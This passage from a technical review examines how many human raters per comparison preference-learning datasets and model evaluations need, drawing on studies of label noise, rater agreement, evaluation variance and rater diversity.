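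However, a few repeated labels don't help much when raters are very inaccurate. If raters are right 60% of the time and err independently, a majority of three is still wrong on 35% of examples. At 83% accuracy, three votes more than halve the errors. So when raters are bad enough for repetition to be worthwhile, a developer may need far more than three raters per comparison, or better instructions.

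Chen and colleagues also mention evidence that difficult examples benefit more from additional labels, which suggests varying the number of labels per example. In preference data, however, a difficult example may be one on which raters are split, with no error for additional labels to correct.

### Comparisons chosen by agreement

Gooding and Mansoor tested how agreement among raters affects a reward model, using the comparisons of Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues. They kept only comparisons that more than one person had judged and built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each. One set had the highest agreement and another the lowest. For both, they preferred comparisons that many people had judged. The third had a mix of agreement levels matching the full dataset, and the fourth was a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested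 it on 1,267 other comparisons.

The model trained on mixed agreement was the most accurate and improved fastest, and the one trained on low agreement was clearly the worst. The model trained on high agreement did well but was not the best. Gooding and Mansoor's explanation is that the reward model learns little about what distinguishes a good summary from a very good one when a pair has an obvious loser.

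They also checked the reward models against expert ratings of news summaries, which differ from Reddit summaries in subject and length. The table gives the rank correlation between each reward model's scores and the experts' ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Training comparisons | Coherence | Consistency with the source | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
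| Low agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| High agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixed agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The low-agreement model again came last, with an average correlation of 0.13. The other three averaged between 0.57 and 0.63, with the random-sample model highest. Gooding and Mansoor note that the random and mixed sets had similar distributions of agreement, because few comparisons had repeated labels to choose from. Yet the two models' correlations for consistency were 0.69 and 0.35. If similar data can produce such different results, the order of the top three could easily change with another sample.

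Finally, they used each reward model to train a small summariser and measured how much its summaries overlapped with reference summaries, using three ROUGE scores. The summariser trained with the mixed-agreement reward model scored highest before it began to overfit, and the one trained with the low-agreement reward model scored lowest. High agreement did not raise two of the three scores. But ROUGE is a poor measure of quality. In the same comparison with expert ratings, the high-agreement reward model correlated more strongly with the ratings than any of the three ROUGE scores did, on all four qualities. The summariser trained with it may therefore have improved in ways that ROUGE does not measure.

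The experiment varied which pairs of summaries the reward models were trained on, so it isn't evidence about the number of raters. Each model had 2,000 comparisons, and none of the four sets tested one label against several on the same comparisons. A pair on which 22 people split 11 to 11 doesn't become a high-agreement pair when more people judge it, and it would have been just as uninformative with a single label.

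Evenly split pairs alone are poor training data because a linear reward model can't learn from them whether raters like or dislike a quality. Suppose raters value accuracy and brevity equally, and in every pair one summary is more accurate while the other is briefer by the same amount. Raters split evenly each time. The model can learn from those votes that the two qualities matter equally, but a population that dislikes both equally would produce the same votes. To tell the two populations apart, the model needs at least some pairs that most people judge the same way. The low-agreement model's slightly negative correlation with coherence is consistent with this, although chance could also explain it.

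The result also doesn't justify paying several people per comparison to find the right mix. The random sample already contained a mix of agreement levels, and the reward model trained on it was about as good as the one trained on the deliberately mixed set. Gooding and Mansoor suggest applying the finding more cheaply by generating pairs with an obvious difference in quality, labeling them automatically, and saving human raters for the closer pairs.

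### Majority labels or every vote

Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of training a reward model on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. One used the majority label for each comparison, and the other used every rater's label as a separate training example. Both used the same language model with 8 billion parameters. They tested the reward models on 500 new comparisons from each dataset and counted how often they agreed with the individual raters. For HelpSteer2, they also trained models to predict the helpfulness scores directly.

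| Type of reward model | Training labels | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Majority | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Bradley-Terry | Every vote | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Predicts helpfulness scores | Majority | – | 66.9% |
| Predicts helpfulness scores | Every vote | – | 67.5% |

Majority labels were ahead by 1.5 and 0.5 points with the Bradley-Terry model, and behind by 0.6 points when the model predicted scores. These differences are too small to interpret, because an accuracy of about 66% on 500 comparisons with one verdict each has a standard error of 2.1 points. Using all four MultiPref verdicts could at best reduce that to about 1.1 points.

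A fairer calculation accounts for the fact that both models were tested on the same comparisons. Only the comparisons on which they chose different answers can affect the gap. Assuming they differed on 15% of the comparisons, the standard error of the gap would be at most 1.7 points, and even the largest of the three gaps would be within one standard error of zero. Under the same assumption, it would take about 2,700 test comparisons to bring two standard errors down to 1.5 points. Retraining each model with a different random seed might also change the result.

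Keeping every vote had a larger effect on how confident the reward model was. On MultiPref comparisons where no rater rejected the majority's choice, the model trained on majority labels gave an average probability of 0.79 to the answer it ranked higher, compared with 0.67 for the model trained on every vote. Where most raters had called a tie, the averages were 0.66 and 0.58, so the model trained on every vote was closer to the even odds that a tie suggests. HelpSteer2 showed the same pattern, but the differences were only three or four percentage points. These results agree with the theory that majority labels exaggerate the scores, although the averages alone don't show which model was better calibrated overall.

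Like the experiment on agreement, this one doesn't measure the benefit of extra raters. Both methods used every label the project had bought, and no model was trained on a single label per comparison. A developer who already has four votes per comparison can conclude that training on the individual votes instead of the majority label probably makes little difference to accuracy, but can't tell from this result whether the last three votes were worth buying.

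### What noise does to the policy

The experiments so far measured reward models or used a rough measure of the policy. In simulations, researchers can set the error rate and then observe how the resulting policy behaves. Two sets of experiments did this with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n answers to each prompt and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. A larger n optimizes more strongly against the reward model, much as longer reinforcement learning does.

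In one set of experiments, researchers replaced human raters with language models using 13 different prompts and settings, then reversed 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of their judgments at random before training the reward model. At 0% and 17.5%, quality kept rising as n, the number of answers the reward model scored, grew. At 25% and 35%, quality rose and then fell, because with more answers to choose from, the highest-scoring one was more often one that the reward model had overrated.

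A short calculation shows how costly these reversals are. If a share η of verdicts is reversed, a true preference probability p appears in the data as

$$p' = \eta + (1 - 2\eta)\,p$$

The distance from even odds is multiplied by 1 − 2η. For a close comparison, the random variation in the votes hardly changes, so the same precision requires 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many votes.

| Verdicts reversed | Verdicts needed to match one clean verdict | Reversals left after a majority of three | Quality as n grew |
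|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5% | 2.4 | 8% | Kept rising |
| 25% | 4 | 16% | Rose, then fell |
| 35% | 11 | 28% | Rose, then fell |

With a fixed set of comparisons, three votes on each would cut reversals from 25% to 16%, which is below the level at which quality kept rising, so the extra labels might well prevent the decline. With a fixed budget, the benefit is less clear because the developer would have only a third as many comparisons. By the measure in the table, those would carry about 63% as much information as single labels on the full set. Because the number of comparisons stayed the same, the experiment can't show whether the share of wrong labels or the total information matters more.

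The researchers also separated random reversals from disagreement between the simulated raters. Quality declined with a single rater and 25% reversals, but not with all 13 raters and no added reversals. It declined most with both the 13 raters and the reversals. This suggests that independent noise does more damage than variety among raters, at least when the raters are AI models with fairly similar opinions.

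Human judges then compared several finished policies with an older OpenAI model. The starting policy won 44% of the time. Training on one consistent GPT-4 rater raised this to 50%, but training on the noisy pool left it at 43%, so that much noise cancelled the benefit of preference learning. However, the pool was noisier than human raters. Its verdicts differed from the majority of three others 43% of the time, compared with 35% for human raters and 10% for the single GPT-4 rater.

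The policy trained on single human verdicts won 55% of the time, five points more than the policy trained on GPT-4's verdicts, although the human verdicts were far less consistent. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly two points, so the lead is suggestive rather than conclusive. Still, it fits the idea that raters who have the right preferences but make independent errors can be more useful than a rater who is consistently slightly off. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the effects may be larger or smaller with current models.

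Another set of simulations made errors more realistic by making them depend on the difference in quality between two answers. A strong reward model's scores served as the true preferences, and simulated raters were more likely to choose wrongly when the two scores were close. Researchers varied the overall error rate from 5% to 38% with 40,000 comparisons, then measured the quality of the best of 500 answers.

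Policies generally improved less as label errors increased, but how much less depended on how the reward model was trained. The Bradley-Terry model did best when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. With more errors, an ordinary classifier did better. It was trained to predict from each answer alone whether that answer had won its comparison. Like the noise layer that Chen and colleagues tested, this change in the training method reduced the damage from errors without extra labels.

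Both sets of simulations leave out the errors that human raters share, so they show repeated labelling at its best.

### Checking each label more carefully

A developer can help one person judge better instead of asking more people. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Skywork-Reward-V2* while building a collection of 40 million comparisons from public datasets. The same human raters checked three similar subsets of the data. On the first, they saw only the conversation and the two answers. On the second, they also had notes on the task, such as how controversial it was and what a good answer needed. On the third, they had those notes and a strict protocol that required them to use a search engine for factual claims and a language model to run any code.

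| How raters checked the labels | Average reward model score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| No new data | 71.0 | – |
| Conversation and answers only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| With notes on the task | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| With notes, search and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before any checking, reward models trained on the three subsets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from plain reading could be chance, but the 3.2-point gain almost certainly isn't. More votes from people who only read the answers wouldn't necessarily produce a gain that large, because averaging can't remove errors that raters share, whereas looking up a claim can.

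The experiment doesn't account for the methods' different costs. Looking up facts and running code take time, and the same money might have paid for several quick verdicts. The benefit may also be limited to questions with checkable answers, since several of the tests behind the average score measure correctness and a search engine doesn't help raters judge the quality of a poem.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues also tried a panel of AI raters. Each model judged a comparison several times, and they combined the results first within each model and then across models. Filtering the data by the panel's verdicts raised the average score by only 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 points for filtering by human raters. Showing the AI raters similar comparisons that people had already judged added another 0.9 points. So repeated judgments from several models helped very little without human guidance, although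 there was no single AI rater to compare the panel with. Newer models may be better judges.

Their results suggest that breadth helps only when the comparisons are checked. In an early version of the collection, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons did not improve on the starting model. Adding more checked comparisons kept improving the reward model, and about 290,000 of them were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion.

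This may be because many of the unchecked labels were systematically wrong. When Liu, Zeng and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in comparisons that had failed their checks, adding this data improved the reward model. Swapping random labels would not have helped, so most of the rejected labels must have been wrong by the standard of those checks. Labelling more comparisons helps when errors are independent and labels are right more often than not, but much of the public data came from AI raters, which can repeat the same mistakes across millions of comparisons.

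These experiments therefore don't conflict with the result that labeling 12,000 comparisons once is better than labeling 4,000 three times. Chen and colleagues bought labels from people who were mostly right on questions with correct answers, while Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected labels of unknown quality from more than 40 sources. Choosing between more labels per comparison and more comparisons makes sense only after a developer has checked a sample of the labels and found them reasonably accurate.

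### The missing comparison

A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that directly tested how using several human raters per comparison, rather than one, affects the trained policy. Such a study may exist, but recent research on labelling budgets has mostly been about which comparisons to label.

*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) tested ways of choosing pairs to compare and found that the best method depends on whether the budget is tight or almost unlimited. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) used a method from experimental design that selects the comparisons expected to determine the reward model's parameters most precisely. This method beat the alternatives with batches of 125 to 1,000 labels, and the results favoured small batches with frequent retraining. Neither paper shows how many people should judge each pair.

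Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, did train policies with the resulting reward models, on simulated control tasks rather than text. They keep track of many plausible reward models and choose the next comparison Q by how much its verdict y should reduce the uncertainty between them:

$$\text{gain}(Q) = H(y \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(y \mid \theta, Q)\big]$$

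H measures uncertainty in bits, and θ stands for one of the plausible reward models. The first term is high when the verdict is hard to predict. The second subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the developer knew the right reward model.

The same formula can help decide whether to ask a second rater. Suppose two reward models are equally plausible, and one gives answer A a 90% chance of winning while the other gives it 10%. A rater's verdict then provides 0.53 bits of information about which model is right. If the first rater chooses A, a second verdict on the same comparison adds only 0.21 bits, because one model is already much more plausible. A new comparison about an unrelated question would still provide 0.53 bits. But if both models put the chance at 50%, a verdict provides no information, because both predict the same split among raters. By this measure, new comparisons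 are usually more useful than second verdicts, and there is no reason to keep collecting votes on a known split.

Zhou and Biyik collect one label per query, so they don't test this prediction. Their method needed fewer labels than the alternatives to learn a good reward model, but the policies trained with it were only about as good as those from other methods. A saving in labels may therefore be hard to detect in the final policy.

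These methods often assume that all raters are equally reliable. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a common extension that gives each rater a separate reliability parameter, so a developer can choose which rater to ask as well as which comparison to label. If raters differ greatly in reliability, one label from a reliable rater may be better than several from average ones.

A direct test would be possible with data that already exist. MultiPref's four verdicts per comparison are enough to train three reward models:

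| Training set | Comparisons | Verdicts per comparison | Total verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single labels | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Same comparisons, more raters | 10,000 | 4 | 40,000 |
| Same budget, more raters | 2,500 | 4 | 10,000 |

The second model would show what extra raters add when the comparisons are fixed, and the third what they add when the budget is fixed. Each reward model would then train a policy, and new raters would compare the policies' answers. Training once on majority labels and once on separate votes would show whether the way votes are combined changes the result. Each version would need several training runs, since the differences are likely to be small.

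*ResponseRank* includes something close to the first training set, because it draws one of the four verdicts at random. But its smaller training sets aren't suitable for measuring breadth. To keep enough verdicts from each person, the researchers added all of one rater's comparisons at a time until they reached the size they wanted. A training set half the size therefore has roughly half as many raters, and any loss of accuracy could come from either change. A direct test would need to draw the 2,500 comparisons at random from the full set, so that nearly all of the 227 raters contribute to each reward model.

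## How many raters an evaluation needs

A model learns from thousands of comparisons and can average out mistakes across similar ones. An evaluation usually has to show which of two systems is better, and the result should hold if someone repeats the test with new items and raters.

A team planning a test chooses the number of items, N, and the number of raters who judge each item, K. If the total number of ratings, N × K, is fixed, more raters per item means fewer items. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) found that a reliable test often needs more than ten raters per item, while *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) recommends one. The two studies measured different things, and tests of preference models can resemble either.

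### Item variance and rater variance

Suppose raters compare answers from systems A and B to N prompts, and the result is A's win rate, meaning the share of votes that go to A. Let p_i be the share of all possible raters who would prefer A's answer to prompt i. If a new person casts each vote, the variance of the measured win rate is

$$\text{variance} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{N} + \frac{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}{NK}$$

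The item part exists because A does better on some prompts than on others, so a different set of prompts would give a different win rate. The rater part exists because different people would vote differently on the same prompts. Adding raters reduces only the rater part, while adding prompts reduces both.

The two numerators follow from the agreement rate and A's true win rate. The average of p_i(1 − p_i) is half the rate at which two raters disagree, so it is 0.14 if they agree 72% of the time, as on the Reddit summaries. If A's true win rate is 55%, the numerators add up to 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475, which leaves 0.1075 for the items. The table shows three ways to divide 1,000 ratings, with variances in squared percentage points. The last column gives the chance that the test finds A's lead statistically significant at the 5% level.

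| Prompts × raters | Item part | Rater part | Standard error | Chance of detecting A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 points | 89% |
| 200 × 5 | 5.4 | 1.4 | 2.6 points | 48% |
| 50 × 20 | 21.5 | 1.4 | 4.8 points | 18% |

The rater part is the same in every row because the total number of ratings is the same. With 50 prompts and 20 raters per prompt, the 1,000 ratings are only as precise as about 108 ratings each on a different prompt.

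Extra raters do help if the team can't get more prompts. With 200 prompts, going from one rater to five lowers the standard error from 3.5 points to 2.6, but even unlimited raters would leave it at 2.3. They also help if prompts are expensive. When each new prompt costs as much as f votes, the best number of raters per prompt is

$$K = \sqrt{f \times \frac{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}}$$

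In the example, a prompt that costs five votes justifies two or three raters.

The variance formula assumes that every vote comes from a different person. But a small group often judges many prompts, and someone who likes long answers will tend to favour the wordier system. Suppose raters' personal win rates for A have a standard deviation of 10 points. If five people divide the 1,000 prompts among them, the standard error is 4.7 points instead of the formula's 1.6, and more prompts would barely reduce it. With a hundred people judging ten prompts each, the standard error falls to 1.8. A test therefore needs enough people overall, even if only one of them judges each prompt.

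### Matching the spread of opinion

*Forest vs Tree* comes from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026), who also co-wrote *Forest vs Tree*, compare the choice to reviewing a restaurant. A thousand people could each try one meal, or 20 people could all try the same 50 meals. These two options are the first and last rows of the table above.

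The systems in this study label texts, for example as toxic or not, and are scored against the raters' labels. This is closer to testing a reward model than to testing a policy.

Pandita and colleagues built a simulator because few real datasets have enough ratings per item. They fitted it to five datasets so that the simulated labels varied within and between items much as the real ones did. For each item, the simulator draws K labels for the human panel and K for each of two systems. System A draws from the same distribution as the humans, while system B draws from a slightly distorted version, which makes it worse by design. The simulator scores both systems against the panel and calculates how likely a gap at least that large would be if the systems were equally good. They tested budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings, with up to 500 per item.

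One dataset has toxicity labels for social media comments, and another, from the DICES collection, has safety labels for chatbot conversations. D3code has judgements of offensiveness from 21 countries. JobsQ1 and JobsQ3 cover different questions about the same 2,000 job-related tweets. The table gives the smallest budget at which the test could distinguish A from B, and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget. Accuracy is how often a system's most common label matches the panel's. Total variation compares the share of responses each label received. With two labels, it is the difference between the share of human responses and the share of system responses that gave one of those labels.

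| Dataset | Possible labels | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: best K | Total variation: budget | Total variation: best K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2 | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 3 | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2 | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| JobsQ1 | 5 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| JobsQ3 | 12 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For accuracy, using many items with one or two raters each worked best on every dataset except JobsQ3. As the number of raters per item (K) grows, both systems' most common labels match the panel's more often, so the accuracy gap between the systems shrinks, and the test also has fewer items on which to detect it. JobsQ3 is probably an exception because it takes more votes to find the most popular of 12 labels. In simulations with uneven label frequencies, the best K for accuracy was 1 with two labels, 2 with three, 4 with four, 10 with five and 80 with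 twelve. A comparison has two possible verdicts, or three with ties, so this pattern suggests using one or two raters per comparison.

Measuring total variation takes more raters because one vote is almost no evidence of how raters split on an item. Suppose 77% of raters prefer the more popular answer in every comparison. One model chooses that answer 77% of the time, matching the raters exactly, and an overconfident model chooses it 92% of the time. The table shows the average gap between each model and a panel when both give K responses per comparison.

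| Responses per comparison | Gap for the model at 77% | Gap for the model at 92% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.15 |

With one response per comparison, the overconfident model appears to match people better, because always choosing the popular answer is the best way to match a single vote. Adding comparisons would only make this wrong conclusion more certain. With five responses the models are nearly tied, and with 20 the better one is clearly ahead. A reward model trained on majority labels is overconfident in the same way.

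### How far to trust the larger panels

The largest values of K leave few items. A budget of 500 ratings with 80 per item covers about six DICES conversations, and a budget of 250 with 240 per item covers a single tweet. This can be enough in the simulator because the same rule makes system B worse on every item. A real system may fail on medical questions and do well on everything else, which six conversations could easily miss. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one kind of distortion and did not collect new ratings to check the results, because their laboratory couldn't afford to.

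The best K also depends on how one defines reliability. The table of budgets uses p-values. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead, the best K for total variation was between 1 and 8 on all five datasets, compared with 40 to 240 using p-values. Larger panels widened the interval, but also the measured gap between the systems.

Another of their simulations fixed the budget at 2,500 ratings of toxicity and recorded how often system A scored better than B:

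| Items × raters | A ahead on accuracy | A ahead on total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 × 1 | 86% | 86% |
| 500 × 5 | 70% | 78% |
| 250 × 10 | 65% | 77% |
| 50 × 50 | 48% | 80% |
| 10 × 250 | 23% | 87% |

Many of the remaining cases in the bottom row for accuracy are probably ties, because ten items allow only eleven possible scores. One rater per item did about as well as 250 on total variation, and the designs in between did worse. Korn and Welty similarly argue that the usual three to five raters provide neither enough breadth nor enough depth. But the single ratings may have done well only because the simulated distortion rarely resembled the overconfidence in the example above.

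A reward model makes the problem easier because it states a probability instead of giving one label at a time. The simulator doesn't cover systems of this kind. If the model gives an answer probability q and a share p of raters prefer it, the expected squared error against one random vote, counted as 1 or 0, is

$$(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term, p(1 − p), is the same for every model. In the example, the model that says 77% has an expected error of 0.177 and the one that says 92% has 0.200, so single votes are enough to rank them correctly. The difference between two models' errors on a comparison depends on the votes only through their average. The variance therefore splits as it did for win rates, and a fixed budget gives the most precise estimate when it is spent on many comparisons judged once each. Log loss has the same property. To find out how far the better model is from perfect,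 the team also needs to estimate p(1 − p), which it can do by collecting a second vote on some comparisons.

Numerical ratings raise the same issue. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated systems that predict the average human rating of each item. They found that five to ten responses per item were too few for many common measures, and that collecting as many as 100 per item could be the best use of a fixed budget. They contrast this with Lin and co-authors (2014), who suggested that for training data it is better to collect more items with one response each.

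### Ranking systems by average quality

Riley and colleagues studied machine translation, where professional translators judge the systems' output directly. The translators marked each error as major or minor, a formula turned these marks into a score, and each system's result was its average score. The data covered 181 documents translated into German by 15 systems and into Chinese by 13. Three translators judged every translation of a document.

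Riley and colleagues drew simulated studies from these ratings, with either one translator judging each of n documents or two translators judging each of n/2 documents, so the number of ratings was the same. They then measured how likely a repeat study, with newly drawn documents, was to agree with the direction of every significant difference between systems in the original.

Studies with one rating per document gave consistently more stable rankings for both languages, as the variance formula predicts, because an average score doesn't require a precise estimate for each document. *Forest vs Tree* found that more raters helped most when the measure compared opinions item by item. Riley and colleagues cite a 2015 translation study that concluded an accurate score for each item takes at least 15 ratings from crowdworkers. So the number of raters needed depends more on whether the result is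 an average or a score for each item than on the type of text.

Riley and colleagues say that whether to add documents or ratings depends on which contributes more noise. Under the simple formula, however, rating n/2 documents twice gives a higher variance than rating n documents once, as long as documents differ at all. The increase is smaller when rater variance is large, but a second rating is worthwhile only when new documents are unavailable or have a cost of their own. The experiment used expert raters and at most three ratings per document, so it doesn't show what happens with large panels of less experienced people.

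When the same translator judged every system's version of a document, the rankings for German were about twice as stable as when different translators could judge different versions. A harsh translator who judges every version lowers every system's score, so the ranking is mostly unaffected. Pairwise comparisons have this advantage automatically because the same rater sees both answers.

### When the same people judge many items

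The simulations in *Forest vs Tree* assumed that new people rated each item. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They resampled real ratings while keeping track of who gave them. All 123 DICES raters had judged all 350 conversations, so the new method drew a group of raters and used their verdicts on every conversation it drew. The toxicity raters had worked in batches of 20 comments, so it drew raters batch by batch. They compared this method with a simpler one that drew new raters for each item.

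The table shows results for mean absolute error, which compares the shares of labels on each item much as total variation does. The distortion is the fraction of the worse system's responses that the researchers changed at random.

| Data | Distortion | New raters for each item: budget | Best K | Same raters across items: budget | Best K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 0.3 | 1,000 | 40 | 1,000 | 100 |
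| DICES | 0.2 | 1,000 | 80 | 2,500 | 100 |
| Toxicity | 0.3 | 500 | 9 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Toxicity | 0.2 | 1,000 | 8 | 2,500 | 10 |

Following the raters raised the best K in every row and raised the budget needed to detect the difference in three of the four. The best values of K are approximate, because the researchers tried every number up to 10 but only multiples of 20 after that. They stopped at 100, so the best K for DICES may be higher.

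For accuracy at a distortion of 0.3, the best K stayed at 40 on DICES and 1 on toxicity, but the number of ratings needed on toxicity rose from 500 to 2,500. An evaluation can therefore need five times as many ratings without needing more raters per item. At a distortion of 0.2, no budget up to 50,000 ratings was enough to separate the two systems on DICES by accuracy, whereas 25,000 had been enough with new raters for each item.

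These results don't show that people have to judge the same items. When the same K people judge every DICES conversation, K is also the total number of people in the test, so raising it both reduces the effect of personal habits and improves the estimate for each item. For an average, spreading the ratings across more people is enough to get the first benefit. In the win-rate example, personal win rates had a standard deviation of 10 points. If everyone judges every prompt, the best design for 1,000 ratings is about ten people and 100 prompts, with a standard error of 4.7 points. If 100 people each judge ten prompts that no one else judges, the same number of ratings gives a standard error of 1.8 points.

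### One vote or the majority of five

Adding raters can also change what a test measures. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, compared two designs in a simulation about using language models to label texts for social science. Each simulated text belonged to one of two groups, and raters assigned it to one of three categories. Both designs used 500 judgements. One collected one vote on each of 500 texts, and the other collected five votes on each of 100 texts and kept the most popular category.

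The groups differed by 24 percentage points in how often a single vote chose a given category, but by 34 points in how often that category won among five votes. Both figures are correct, but they measure different quantities. Wang and Li warn that their two designs therefore don't test whether more texts or more votes give a better estimate of the same quantity.

Estimates from human labels alone had a typical error of 3.75 points with one vote per text and 8.24 points with five. The five-vote error was 2.2 times as large, about what one would expect from having a fifth as many texts. The effects in the five-vote design were also about 40% larger, but its error relative to effect size was still more than 50% greater.

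The same problem affects win rates. A system that 55% of raters prefer on every prompt wins 59% of majority votes when five raters judge each prompt. Two teams could publish different win rates for the same systems just because they hired different numbers of raters per prompt. Reporting the share of individual votes avoids this.

### Evidence from pairwise comparisons

None of these studies tested the choice between more items and more raters on pairwise preferences. *Forest vs Tree* and the 2026 study that followed raters used labels for single texts or conversations, and Homan and colleagues used numerical ratings. Riley and colleagues' translators scored one translation at a time, even when the same person judged every system's version, and Wang and Li used simulated categories.

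The variance formula applies to win rates as well as to average scores, so the case for judging many prompts once each should also hold for pairwise tests. The panel sizes in *Forest vs Tree* are less likely to carry over, because they depend on the labels, the datasets and how the simulator makes one system worse. A direct test could apply Riley and colleagues' method to MultiPref. Some simulated studies would have 1,000 comparisons judged once and others 250 judged four times, and the test would check which design ranks the same systems more consistently. With only four verdicts per comparison, MultiPref can't show how larger panels would affect tests of how well a model matches the spread of opinion. That would require a dataset with dozens of raters per comparison and a record of who cast each vote.

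## Whether different kinds of raters add more than extra raters of one kind

A developer adding a sixth rater can choose one like the first five or a different kind, such as a person from another country, a specialist, an AI model or the user who asked the question. A different kind of rater adds more than a similar one if it makes different mistakes or has preferences that the first five lack. It can do harm if it is much less accurate or judges a different quality from the one the developer asked about.

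### What a different rater can add

By the formula for shared errors, five raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.3 independent raters. A sixth rater of the same kind raises this to 2.4, while a sixth whose errors are unrelated to theirs raises it to 3.0. The gap widens when a whole second group joins:

| Panel | Independent raters it is worth |
|---|---|
| Ten from one group | 2.7 |
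| A hundred from one group | 3.3 |
| Five from each of two groups, errors correlated at 0.1 across groups | 3.7 |
| Five from each of two groups, errors unrelated across groups | 4.5 |

So ten people from two groups can provide more information than a hundred from one.

An independent sixth rater can help even if she is less accurate than the others. In this example, she is more useful than another rater of the same kind as the first five as long as the variance of her errors is less than four times theirs. Above about 4.8 times, giving her an equal vote makes the average worse than it was with five raters. This assumes that all the raters are trying to judge the same thing. If the developer asks which answer is more accurate and the new rater always picks the more polite one, hiring more people like her makes the result a worse measure of accuracy.

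When raters differ in taste, the main concern is that the pool may leave out some groups of users. Suppose half of all users belong to a group in which 70% prefer answer A, and the other half to a group in which 40% do, so that 55% prefer A overall. A pool drawn only from the first group will give an estimate near 70%, which is 15 points too high, and adding more raters from that group won't correct it. Five raters from each group give an estimate with a standard error of 15 points. Ten raters split evenly between the groups therefore come about as close to the true share as any number from one group, and adding more raters from both groups reduces the error further.

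### How much groups differ

Researchers have built datasets for studying group differences in two ways. In DICES, every rater judged every conversation, so a difference between groups can't come from the conversations they saw. But with only 123 raters, each group is small, and its scores may reflect the habits of a few individuals. PRISM has 1,500 people from 75 countries, but Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that each prompt had only one rater and the median person had six conversations. If two groups give different scores in PRISM, they may have different standards or may have discussed different things.

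Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five AI answers to prompts about gender, using a five-point scale for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers, with about three raters per answer.

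They report that men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did. The 18% is a difference in odds (an odds ratio of 0.82), not in scores. If half of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 45% of otherwise similar men would. The table converts the main differences in the same way.

| Raters compared | Quality | Odds ratio | Share who agree, if 50% of the second group do |
|---|---|---|---|
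| Men with women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men with women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives with liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 56% |
| Black with White raters | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 59% |
| Black with White raters | Sensitivity | 1.58 | 61% |
| Ages 51–60 with 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 | 37% |

Group membership explains very little of the variation between individual ratings. The regression behind these figures treats each rating as a coarse measurement of a hidden continuous score, and the random part of that score has a variance of π²/3, or 3.29. If a share w of raters have a trait that shifts the score by b, the trait adds b²w(1 − w) to the variance. For gender and toxicity, b is about 0.2 and w is about one half, so gender adds 0.01, or 0.3% of the random part. Gender, age, politics, ethnicity and country together add roughly 1% of the random part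 for each of the five qualities. Women disagreed with one another about toxicity as much as men did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38 in both groups.

The share of raters who find an answer toxic would be about 2.5 percentage points lower on an all-male panel than in a gender-balanced population. With three raters, chance alone moves the measured share by about 29 points, and it takes 400 raters to reduce the effect of chance to 2.5 points. The raters' gender therefore has almost no effect on the label for a single answer, but it can still matter over thousands of training examples, because chance errors largely cancel and the difference between men and women remains.

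Even then, the difference may not affect comparisons. If men find every answer slightly less toxic than women do, both groups will usually still choose the same answer from a pair. The regression estimated only overall shifts like this, so it can't show whether the groups rank answers differently.

Groups differ much more on some questions. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians about privileges for the Bumiputera, the Malay and indigenous population. Overall, 49% supported the privileges and 48% favoured equal treatment, but 73% of Malay respondents supported them. An all-Malay panel would overstate support by 24 points. A project that covers both politics and spreadsheet formulas may need a carefully balanced pool of raters for the politics and hardly any balancing for the formulas.

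### Training on one group's ratings

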